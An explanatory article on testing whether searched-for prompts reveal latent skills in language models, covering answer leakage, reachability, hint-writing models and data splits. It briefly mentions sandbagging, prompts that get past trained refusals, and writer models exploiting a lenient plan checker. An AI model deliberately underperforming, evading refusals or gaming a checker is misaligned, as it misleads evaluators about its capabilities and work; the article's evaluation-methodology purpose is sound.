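# Transfer of discovered prompts to held-out problems as a test of latent skill

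## What the transfer test claims

The transfer test checks whether a language model has a skill that it does not show under ordinary questioning. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given, called the prompt. Researchers can search automatically for prompts that raise a model's score on a type of problem. A higher score could mean that the new prompt elicits a skill the model already had, or that the prompt itself supplies the answers. To tell which, researchers fix the prompt and try it on problems that were not used in the search.

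### How a prompt search works

A prompt usually consists of an instruction and a problem. Changing the instruction does not change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, therefore identify a model with only its architecture and weights. They treat the prompt as one of the background conditions of a test, like the light in the room where an expert inspects a vase.

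Most prompts are ordinary text, known as hard prompts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) contrasts them with soft prompts, which are learned vectors inserted into the model's input. A search can produce either kind.

*promptolution* (2025), which introduces a software library for automatic prompt optimization, describes it as a systematic search through possible prompts. The search often works even without access to the model's internals. The basic loop is to propose prompts, score them on example problems, keep the best and repeat. In *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026), for instance, one of the search procedures shows a language model the earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and instructs it to write new ones that should score higher.

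*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuller version of the procedure. The researchers ran a base prompt on a first set of examples and collected the questions that the model got wrong. They put these failures and the current prompt into a longer "meta-prompt", which a language model used to write revised versions. They scored the revisions on a second set of examples and kept the best, for at most three rounds. They ran the final prompt on a separate test set only after the search had ended. The largest of these searches used 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing among the revisions.

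Correct answers are available throughout a prompt search. *The Prompt Report* (2024) describes a method called ProTeGi, in which a language model criticizes the current prompt after seeing both the outputs and the true answers. Nothing in this loop stops those answers from ending up in the next prompt. Reading the winning prompt does not always reveal whether it contains them, since *The Prompt Report* also notes a method that often selects grammatically nonsensical text.

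### Why a model may fail a task it could do

Some failures have little to do with skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a lack of capability, because the cause may be an unstable output, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that parses the answer incorrectly. Other failures are systematic. A model may refuse a harmful request because its developers trained it to, and the right prompt can get past the refusal. A model may also underperform deliberately, which *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls sandbagging.

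Harding and Sharadin borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is what an observer sees on a given occasion. Prompts can improve performance in at least two ways. A few worked examples at the start of the prompt help to get the model working on the intended task. Harding and Sharadin think an instruction to reason step by step instead helps a model that is already working on the task to succeed more often.

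### Per-problem and shared claims

Suppose that a search has succeeded. The result could support either of two claims about a model and a class of problems:

- **Per-problem claim:** for each problem in the class, there is some prompt that yields the right answer.
- **Shared claim:** there is one prompt that yields the right answer on most problems in the class.

The difference lies in the order of "each" and "some". Each lock in a building can have some key that opens it without any one key opening every lock.

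Simple addition shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose a model can follow instructions and copy text but cannot add. Harding and Sharadin give this prompt as an example: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model correctly outputs 57. A researcher could write one such prompt for each of ten sums and score ten out of ten. Such a prompt exists for every one of the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so the per-problem claim holds for all of them even though the model cannot add. The instruction to output 57 is nearly useless as a shared prompt, because only 38 of those sums equal 57.

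A single prompt that lists all ten sums with their answers, used unchanged on every problem, also scores ten out of ten. By contrast, the instruction "Write out your working before you answer" contains no answers. The table gives invented scores for the model that cannot add and for a second model that adds well only when it writes out its working.

| Prompt | Cannot add: ten searched sums | Cannot add: ten new sums | Adds with working: ten searched sums | Adds with working: ten new sums |
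|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate prompt for each sum, with its answer | 10 | no prompt exists yet | 10 | no prompt exists yet |
| One prompt with a list of the ten answers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| One prompt with an instruction to write out working | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The second model scores the same on the searched sums whether the prompt lists answers or calls for working, so only its scores on new sums distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

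Research on prompts normally concerns the shared claim. Yu and colleagues define a task as a finite set of questions with their answers, and they place one prompt in front of every question, which they describe as standard practice. The prompt solves the task if the model's average loss over the whole set is at or below a chosen threshold. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to answer correctly.

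Even the shared claim needs a limit on the prompt's length, because a list of all 8,100 answers would count as a shared prompt for the entire class, and a model that can only copy could pass with it. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's performance on a set of examples carries over reliably to the wider population only if the set is large relative to the prompt's length.

### The inference in steps

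The argument from transfer to latent skill runs as follows:

1. A search found the prompt using one set of problems.
2. The experimenter then froze the prompt, so that every later problem came with the same text.
3. On problems of the same class that the search never saw, the frozen prompt beat a baseline prompt.
4. Therefore the model already had the skill, and the prompt elicited it.

Steps 1 to 3 describe an experiment, and step 4 is an explanation of its result. The explanation can be wrong even if the experiment went exactly as described.

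The objections apply to different steps of the argument. Using a separate prompt for each problem violates step 2, because the experimenter hasn't frozen a prompt. If careless splitting of the data let test problems or close copies of them into the search, the prompt may contain their answers, which undermines step 1 and the word "never" in step 3. A weak baseline or a very small test set also weakens step 3, because the improvement may be slight or due to chance.

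Two further objections accept the whole experiment but dispute step 4. The first is that a prompt can exploit regularities in the data. If most of the correct answers in a dataset are "yes", a prompt that pushes the model towards "yes" will raise its score on unseen problems from that dataset without any skill. The second is that the model may not already have had the skill. If the prompt contains a general method for solving the problems, the model could have learned the skill from the prompt. Researchers can study how often step 4 goes wrong in practice by using models whose skills they know beforehand.

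### Capability under a permitted class of prompts

The claim that a model "can" add is incomplete unless it specifies what help the model may have. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability with this in mind, as the probability that a model succeeds at a task when the experimenter puts the task's prerequisites into a chosen state. One model can thus have three different capabilities on the same task. "Natural" capability is its success rate when the experimenter supplies nothing, "intrinsic" capability is its success rate when the experimenter provides the prerequisites correctly, and the third is its success rate when the experimenter corrupts them.

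The same idea applies to prompts. Let D be a class of problems and P the set of prompts that the evaluator permits. The capability of a model M is then the best success rate that any single permitted prompt achieves:

C(M, D, P) is the maximum, over prompts p in P, of the probability that M answers correctly when given p and a problem x drawn from D.

A latent skill would appear as a large gap between this maximum and the success rate under the usual prompt. The choice of P matters because the gap is zero by definition if P contains only the usual prompt, and the maximum is no evidence of skill if P contains answer lists of unlimited length.

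*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when average performance, rather than maximum performance, over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (direct adjustment of the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. The average is a sensible measure of what users will commonly see, but it is too strict for hidden skills, since a skill that appears under one odd string of text in a thousand is still in the model.

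### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin start from a definition close to the maximum, which they call the orthodox analysis. On this analysis, a model can do something if it does so reliably under some background conditions. They think most practitioners assume something like this, but they reject it because a model can succeed by coincidence. In their example, a model instructed to output 57 gives the correct sum without adding.

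They fix this by adding a condition. A model is able to do X if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. As shorthand, they say that the model "tries" to do X, but the account doesn't require a model to have intentions.

They then offer a two-part behavioral test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the experimenter changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the experimenter changes something irrelevant. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is irrelevant. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part because it still outputs 57 when the correct answer becomes 58. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but it fails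 the second part because its answer can change when only the wording does.

Evaluators test a model on many questions under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that does not count as an attempt, and check whether the remaining attempts reliably succeed. The model has the ability if they do so under at least one set of conditions. Evaluators can therefore use a different prompt for each model, however peculiar, but not a prompt that merely has the model repeat an answer it was given.

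The transfer test carries out the first half of this procedure. It keeps the prompt fixed and changes the problem, which is a relevant change, so an answer that the prompt supplied for an old problem will no longer be right. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about models that have memorized a benchmark, which succeed on the items they have seen and fail on new ones. The transfer test does not include the second half, in which the wording varies and the problem stays the same, so an experimenter has to add that separately.

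The account has several acknowledged limits. Behavior alone cannot settle which explanation of an output is best, and for some skills, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. Results also need caution where a model attempts the task on only a narrow range of questions. For testing latent skill, a further problem is that the account is better at catching leaked answers than leaked methods. Suppose that a prompt spells out column addition in full and the model follows it. The model's answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes both parts of the test and counts as able to add, even though it may not have been able to add before it read the instructions.

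### "Cannot" and "does not"

These distinctions matter most when an evaluator reports on a dangerous skill, such as carrying out a cyberattack. If the report says that the model cannot do something it could do with a better prompt, a user may be the first to find out. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore calls for testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities. An appendix to the EU's code of practice for AI similarly requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as prompt engineering, to minimize under-elicitation, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An evaluator can also make the opposite error and credit the model with a skill it lacks, by overlooking answers hidden in the prompt.

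Readers of published research often cannot tell which error they are facing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the behavior applies only to one testing configuration. They audited papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning mode was on.

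A failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable text prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and many real searches may be far easier. Still, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. An evaluator whose search fails can report which prompts it covered and how long it ran, but not that the skill is absent.

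## Prompts found separately for each problem

Some searches look for a new prompt for each problem, so the transfer test does not apply to them directly. Their results can still be evidence of what the model can do, but the value of that evidence depends on how much information about the correct answer entered the search. Some of these searches start from the answer, while others get only a pass or fail from a checker. In a few systems, a second model writes the prompt after reading the question, without access to the answer.

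### Searches that start from the correct answer

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied language models with the tools of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft towards a desired state. Their starting state is a piece of text. The experimenter places a short prompt in front of it and observes how the model continues. An output is "reachable" if some prompt leads the model to produce it, and all such outputs together form the reachable set. For a starting text x and a limit of k tokens (a token is a word or part of a word):

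R(x, k) is the set of outputs y for which some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model continue x with y.

Reachability allows a different prompt for every pair of text and output, so it is a formal version of the per-problem claim. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the experimenter writes the output in place of the model's continuation, but it allows a prompt that names the output or hints at it.

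To measure reachability, the researchers took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, along with the token that followed each one. For each passage, a program searched for a prompt that would make this token the model's top prediction. It started with prompts of one to three tokens and then tried four, six, eight and ten, stopping at the first success. For the longer prompts it used greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The search succeeded on 97.16% of the passages with Falcon-7b, and on over 97% with each of two other models.

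The program used the correct token as its target when searching for each prompt. Someone who didn't already know how a passage continues would have no target, and so could not find the prompt. The result therefore does not mean that these models can predict the next word of an article 97% of the time if properly prompted.

In other experiments, the same researchers took the 75 continuations that the model ranked as most likely for each of 25 passages and searched for a prompt to produce each one. With Falcon-7b, they succeeded for 89.39% of the continuations, or about 67 of the 75 for an average passage. At most one of the 75 tokens is the true continuation, so about 66 of the tokens they reached for an average passage were wrong. Finding a prompt that produces the right token therefore doesn't show that the model could work out what came next.

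They then drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, down to the least likely token. Prompts could steer Falcon-7b to only 46.43% of these targets, but some of the least likely tokens became the top choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The difference between 97% for real continuations and 46% for these targets probably reflects something the model has learned, since it tends to rank real continuations as likely even without a prompt. However, an experimenter can see that from the ranking without searching for any prompts.

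Bhargava and colleagues suggest that control over the least likely tokens points to untapped capabilities. Their results show that a few tokens can change a model's behavior far more than one would expect from its ordinary probabilities, which matters for misuse. This is evidence of steerability, meaning how easily an experimenter can push a model towards a chosen output. Because the experimenters chose the outputs, the results don't show whether the model can find the right output itself.

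Their mathematical result also concerns steerability. It limits how much a prompt can change the output of a self-attention layer, the part of the model in which tokens exchange information. Take the layer's output when it processes only the fixed text, and let d be the size of the component that points away from the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if d is greater than kγ, where γ is a number that depends on the fixed text and the layer's weights. The limit grows in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. It applies whether or not the desired output is correct.

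Later work found less control over more demanding targets. *GenCtrl* (2026) distinguishes between reaching an output from one starting state and controllability, which requires that every starting state can lead to every output in a given set. It estimates both for current language models and image generators, and finds the models seldom controllable even on simple tasks. But a fully controllable model might still lack the skill to solve problems, since the definition allows a different input for each combination of starting state and desired output.

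### Why reading the prompt may not settle the matter

Reading each prompt and rejecting any that contains the answer would exclude "Whatever I ask, output 57", but not a prompt that depends on the answer without stating it.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how to make hints for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and HLE, a benchmark of very hard questions. The researchers collected correct solutions from strong models. A second model, given the problem, the solution and the answer, rewrote each solution to stop just before the final step. The researchers searched the hints for the answer and found that only a handful stated it. In the other matches, the same string appeared incidentally, for example as an intermediate value. Even so, every hint came from a solution that the researchers knew to be correct, and a solver that receives all but the last step has much less left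 to do.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to check hints for leaked answers. The model compares each hint with the correct answer and flags it if it states that answer or an equivalent value. It is instructed to pass hints that contain only methods, strategies or partial set-ups. This is a sensible rule for catching copied answers, but a hint could reveal most of a solution and still pass.

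A prompt can depend on the answer even when its text gives no hint of it. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a number is prime, but happens to output "yes" after "Think carefully" and "no" after "Take your time". A search that has the answers can score 100% by picking the right phrase for each number. No reader or judge would object to either phrase, because the information about the answer lies in which one the search picked.

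Unreadable prompts make inspection harder still. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and Wakhare (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have a counterpart that is unintelligible to people but makes a model behave similarly. To find one, an experimenter samples the model's continuations of the ordinary prompt and searches for another string of tokens that makes the same continuations likely. A follow-up, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), gives examples from a model trained on children's stories. The sentence "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed" has a counterpart that begins "Timothy telling None display colours page wipes".

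In the follow-up, the researchers also tested which parts of such prompts matter by removing one token at a time and measuring how much the model's behavior changed. A single token, frequently a punctuation mark, often had most of the effect. In the "Timothy" prompt, removing the final exclamation mark changed the behavior more than five times as much as removing any other token. This procedure shows which tokens influence the model, but not whether they convey an answer. The researchers could also distinguish optimized prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy from the model's internal activity. An auditor could use this to detect that a prompt came from a search, but not to learn what information the search had.

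Words shared between a prompt and its target are a more direct clue. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) examined gibberish prompts optimized by search to produce particular texts, and counted the tokens each prompt shared with its target. Some prompts for news articles contained words such as "news" or "title". Such overlap is a reason for suspicion, but the prime number example shows that a prompt can depend on its target without sharing any words with it.

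A gibberish prompt doesn't necessarily leak the answer either. *RLPrompt* (2022) searched for shared prompts that improve performance on a whole task, and the best ones also tended to be gibberish. Many of them still worked well on language models other than the one used in the search. With soft prompts, the nearest readable words may look meaningful but have nothing to do with why the prompt works. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) cites a finding that a soft prompt can be optimized to lie close to any chosen text and remain just as effective.

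An evaluator who wants to rule out answer leakage should examine both the prompt and the data the search could access. A record of that access is often more informative than the prompt.

### Searches that use only a checker's verdict

Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. For example, a program can test whether code runs correctly without containing the finished code. A search can then try one prompt after another until the output passes, without anyone supplying the answer.

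Each verdict from the checker still reveals some information about the answer. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, and each new prompt produces a fresh guess, a search that tries 20 prompts has a probability of 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%, of finding at least one that passes. More generally, if a blind guess passes with probability p, the probability that at least one of n guesses passes is at most n × p. A thousand guesses at a number between one and a million would succeed at most 0.1% of the time. Passing the checker is therefore strong evidence against luck only when the search makes far fewer attempts than there are plausible answers.

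Code suits this kind of search because a random string of text almost never runs. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced a search method in which a language model reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompt. They mainly used it to find shared prompts, but they also tried it as an "inference-time search", run on the same problems that need solving. They put the full list of tasks into both the feedback set and the selection set, which they acknowledge lets GEPA "overfit" the tasks. Overfitting is acceptable if the aim is good code for those tasks, but using every task in the search leaves no unseen problems on which to test a latent skill.

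In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote kernels (small programs for heavy computations) for an AMD chip, using tasks from the NPUEval benchmark. It could revise each kernel up to ten times after seeing compiler errors and performance measurements. The score was the average share of the chip's vector-processing capacity that the kernels used.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with up to ten revisions | 4.25% |
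| The same, with retrieved passages from technical manuals | 16.33% |
| The same, with manuals and another prompt optimizer, MIPROv2 | 19.03% |
| One prompt from GEPA, without retrieval while writing kernels | 26.85% |
| The full GEPA search, without retrieval while writing kernels | 30.52% |

The best individual kernels in the full search used up to 70% of the chip's capacity, so GPT-4o could evidently write much better kernels than it did initially, when it scored 4.25%. But besides verdicts, the search could draw on technical manuals. When a kernel failed, the system could use the error message to find relevant passages and feed them into the next revision of the prompt. GEPA's prompts therefore incorporated expert knowledge that GPT-4o may not have had, which makes 16.33% a fairer baseline than 4.25%.

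The single prompt accounts for most of the improvement, so separate prompts were not essential. But it came from a search on the same tasks, and GPT-4o still received up to ten rounds of feedback when using it. Testing whether it elicits a general skill would require trying it on kernels outside the list.

A second experiment used 35 tasks from KernelBench, in which the model translates modules written with the machine-learning library PyTorch into faster code for Nvidia chips. The share of tasks on which GPT-4o's code beat the PyTorch version rose from near zero to above 20% as the search budget grew. Such a score reflects the model, the checker and the search together, and it means little without the budget, because a longer search gives the system more chances. Agrawal and colleagues call both sets of results early.

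### Writers that work from the question

Another approach is to train a language model to write prompts for a second model, the solver. The experimenter trains the writer on example problems and then freezes its weights. The writer then produces a new prompt for each new problem, without access to the correct answer or feedback on whether the solver's answer is right. Because the writer stays the same across problems, the experimenter can run the transfer test on it.

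*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. A small model, called an advisor, writes advice that is added to the solver's prompt. The advisor is trained using the solver's score as its reward, while the solver is left unchanged. In one version, the advisor also reads a first attempt by the solver before giving advice.

The researchers tested the system on tax calculations, using 75 problems for training and 25 for testing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% on the test problems without advice, 52.0% with advice from an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with advice from the trained one. They also tested translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using 200 training examples and 50 test examples. Advice from a trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to a reference translation from 33.1 to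 45.8. A human expert scores 51.6 on the same measure. Shared prompts from GEPA did not improve on the unaided solver in either task.

These gains are on unseen problems whose answers nobody supplied. However, the advisor could work out an answer itself and pass it on. Asawa and colleagues don't constrain the form of the advice, and the reward is the same whether the advisor writes a useful warning or the final tax bill.

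In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) collected questions about images that their solvers consistently got wrong or consistently got right. For each question, GPT-5 proposed a hint after seeing the correct answer, an explanation of it and the solver's own response. A second copy of GPT-5 edited the hint to remove any direct statement of the answer. If the solver then answered correctly, the researchers added the hint to the training data.

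At this stage, every hint depended on the answer. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to produce similar hints from the image, the question and the name of the solver. They refined it by rewarding hints that corrected errors without making correct answers wrong. Of the 17,056 questions available for development, they reserved 855 for choosing settings and used a separate set of 1,145 for the final test. The model's hints improved several solvers, and the gains carried over to five solvers and three benchmarks not used in its training.

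Hou and colleagues argue that writing a useful hint is easier than answering the question because models make predictable mistakes. When two solvers both got a question wrong, they made the same type of mistake, such as miscounting or misjudging where objects were, 71–76% of the time. A simple classifier could also estimate from the image and question alone whether a solver would fail. Given a random pair of questions, one the solver failed and one it answered correctly, the classifier would assign the failed one a higher risk about 80% of the time. A hint writer can therefore warn that a solver is likely to miscount, even if the writer doesn't know the correct number.

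Their hints must also include at least one item that asks the solver to distinguish between two plausible alternatives. The researchers intend this to keep the answer out of the hint. Such an item could still help a solver that is only guessing, because narrowing four options to two raises its expected score from 25% to 50%. The editor worked only on the training hints, so the finished writer could in principle work out an answer and hint at it.

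### A writer of shared prompts

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) also trained a writer in *RLPE*, but theirs writes one prompt for a whole benchmark after reading records of ten attempts by the solver. The records include the questions, the solver's reasoning, the verdicts and the correct answers. During training, the writer's reward was the solver's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions.

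This reward alone could favor a prompt that simply lists the ten answers, but doing so would not help in the final evaluation, which scored prompts on separate test questions. For that evaluation, the trained writer received ten new batches of ten validation records and wrote a prompt for each. The researchers report no direct check for copied answers.

They trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks. The gains below are in percentage points over the solver's baseline prompt, averaged over the ten prompts.

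| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Gain with untrained writer | Gain with trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 1,000 | 565 | 5.5 | 16.8 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 1,101 | 678 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 979 | 600 | 17.1 | 41.4 |

All three trained writers also did better than the untrained one on JustLogic, a logical deduction benchmark not used in their training. The solver scored 48.4% with its baseline prompt, 50.0% with prompts from the untrained writer and 53.0–54.4% with prompts from the trained ones. GEPA, which searched on JustLogic itself, reached 65.5%. Training thus produced some general ability to write prompts, but the resulting prompts improved the score much less than searching on the task itself did.

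PlanBench also shows how a prompt can exploit a checker. The original version accepts any valid plan, however long. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Singhal and colleagues used as untrained writers for comparison, often wrote prompts that instructed the solver to put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks. This always works, but it avoids the harder problem of finding a short plan. The researchers noticed the loophole after training and switched the evaluation to a version that accepts only the shortest plans. Scores fell by 23.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts, 20.3 with Claude Opus 5's and 15.9 with the trained writer's.

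### Whether the skill lies in the writer or the solver

When a model that writes prompts helps a solver model succeed on unseen problems, the pair has the skill. To credit the solver, an experimenter has to show that the writer is not solving the essential part of each problem. Replacing one model while keeping the other can help show this.

Asawa and colleagues trained a tax advisor with GPT-4.1 mini as the solver, then paired it with the stronger GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 problems, so the average gain was fewer than five problems. The Kalamang advisor had raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but raised GPT-5's by only 1.6, from 46.2 to 47.8. The researchers think the advice filled gaps in GPT-4o mini's knowledge that GPT-5 mostly did not have, although GPT-5 also had less room to improve. If the researchers are right, part of the skill that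 GPT-4o mini displayed came from the advisor.

Replacing the solver gave mixed results for *RLPE*. The writer trained on Enigmata read records of each new solver's attempts and wrote prompts for it. The average gain was 12.3 points for a larger model from the same family as the original solver, but only 1.2 for GPT-5 nano, and three other models got slightly worse. A gain that disappears with a new solver may mean that the writer had learned to correct one model's particular weaknesses. It does not show that the writer had been supplying the answers, since answers would help any solver that can copy.

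A more informative swap would be to give the same advice to a much weaker solver, ideally one that can follow instructions and copy text but cannot do the task. If it also succeeds, the advice contains the solution. Having the writer answer the questions directly would also help. If the writer solves most of them, it could be passing on its answers, but if it fails on problems the solver then gets right, it must be contributing something else.

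Replacing the writer gives less conclusive evidence. With the same solver, the trained tax advisor led to much better results than the untrained one, so training improved the advice. But training could have taught the advisor to calculate taxes or to spot the solver's mistakes. The case for a latent skill in the solver is much stronger if several writers that cannot do the task all help the same solver do it.

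### Dependence on the answer

A discovered prompt is weaker evidence of latent skill if information about the problem's answer reached it by some route other than the question. Such leakage is possible even when problems share a prompt, and a model may have the skill even when each problem has its own prompt. An experimenter can test for leakage by giving the search a wrong answer. If the search leads the model to that answer just as easily, its success with the right answer is little evidence of the model's skill. Bhargava and colleagues in effect ran this test when they steered a model towards dozens of false continuations of the same passage.

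The same test has no effect on a frozen writer that reads only the question, because changing the answer key changes the scoring but not the prompt. With such a writer, the per-problem claim becomes the stronger claim that a single procedure, fixed in advance, produces a successful prompt for most problems in the class. The transfer test can assess that claim as long as the test problems were not used to train the writer or choose among its versions.

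## Separating search data from test data

The transfer test works only if some problems stay out of the search. Researchers usually divide their problems into three sets. The search uses results on a feedback set to write new prompts, and results on a selection set (often called the validation set) to choose among them. After the search ends, researchers run the chosen prompt on the test set.

*BT-APE* (Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of this design to find prompts that sort software requirements into categories such as "functional" and "security". The researchers split the labeled requirements into a pool of examples for writing prompts (30%), a selection set (30%) and a test set (40%). After the first step, the language model that wrote the prompts saw two requirements that the current prompt had classified correctly and two it had misclassified. The researchers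 scored the winning prompt on the test set only once.

### How GEPA uses the three sets

GEPA, the search method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. GEPA scores the original prompt on every problem in the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt to revise, which at first can only be the original. Later, it finds the prompts that have the best score on at least one selection problem and removes any that another prompt outclasses across the board. It draws one of the rest at random, favoring those that lead on more problems.
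3. It runs this prompt on three random problems from the feedback set. It records the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
4. A language model reads the record and rewrites the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three problems. If the score improves, it scores the new prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the candidates. Otherwise, it discards the new prompt.
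6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

The researchers then run the returned prompt on the test set. When a system contains several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for summarizing the search results, GEPA revises one at a time.

The rewriting model reads the feedback problems in full and has instructions to put every specialized fact about the task into the new prompt. This helps produce a good prompt, but a high score on the feedback set may then come from copied facts. For example, one prompt that GEPA wrote for answering questions from Wikipedia includes the suggested search query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which probably came from a feedback problem.

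The rewriting model never reads the selection problems, so it cannot copy from them. However, scores on those problems decide which prompts GEPA revises and which one it returns, and the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose three prompts each have a 60% chance of success on any problem, independently of one another. On 25 selection problems, the best of the three would score about 68% on average, but it would average only 60% on new problems. In practice, different prompts tend to succeed on the same problems, which makes the gap smaller, but comparing more prompts makes it larger.

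*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that early prompting researchers who claimed to teach a model a task from a handful of examples had often used many more to choose the prompt. When Perez, Kiela and Cho chose prompts using only the handful, the prompts did barely better on average than ones chosen at random.

### GEPA's results on the test sets

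Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. The table gives the size of each set and the test scores, in percent, before and after the search.

| Task | Feedback / selection / test problems | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 |
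| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 |
| IFBench (following exact rules about the form of an answer) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45 / 45 / 30 | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | about 123 each | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 |

The average gain was 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2, with a similar search budget, gained 2.6 and 5.6 points. All these gains are on problems the search never used.

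The test sets are not equally demanding. HotpotQA's test problems are of the same kind as those used in the search. On IFBench, the researchers tested the prompts on types of rule that were absent from the search, and the gains were only 1.7 and 4.9 points. For AIME, they searched on problems from 2022–2024 and tested on the 30 problems from 2025, running each one five times. GPT-4.1 Mini's ten-point gain on AIME is equivalent to solving three more problems.

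A variant of GEPA that also merges parts of different candidates scored 28.2% on the IFBench test set with Qwen3 8B, while the original prompts scored 36.9%. GEPA returns the candidate that scores best on the selection set, and the original prompts are one of the candidates, so the returned prompts must have scored at least as well as the originals on that set. Without a test set, the researchers would not have seen that the search had made the system worse.

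Agrawal and colleagues also report that the generalization gap between the selection set and the test set was smaller for GEPA than for MIPROv2. GEPA's prompts consist mainly of instructions and MIPROv2's mainly of worked examples, so this result seems to reverse the earlier finding that worked examples generalize better than instructions. The researchers suggest that newer models are better at following instructions.

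The gap between search and test scores is hard to interpret by itself. On IFBench and AIME, the test problems come from a different source or year, so a lower test score may only mean that they are harder. Comparing two search methods on the same sets controls for this. For latent skill, the more important comparison is between the new prompt and the original on the test set, because a prompt can have a large gap and still improve on the original.

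That comparison also depends on how good the original prompt is. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's aim and searched for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME. The resulting prompt mixed its instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. On the 2025 problems, which the search had not used, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. This happened because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, not because it had become worse at mathematics. A search that started from this bad prompt could gain 66 points on unseen problems just by making the model write its answers properly.

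### How much of a gain survives

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared the gains that prompt searches produced on selection sets with the gains on test sets. They had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini for at most three rounds. The tasks were AIME, IFBench, PUPA, six subjects from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and a legal task that asks whether a statement is hearsay under US rules of evidence. Each test set had only 30 to 66 questions.

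In this study, the selection set usually determined which prompt the search returned. From the second round, GPT-5 was also shown which selection questions its last revision had fixed or broken, along with the correct answers. A gain on this set could therefore come from a lucky choice of prompt or from details copied into it, so Mitra and Mahmud treat the set as part of the search data.

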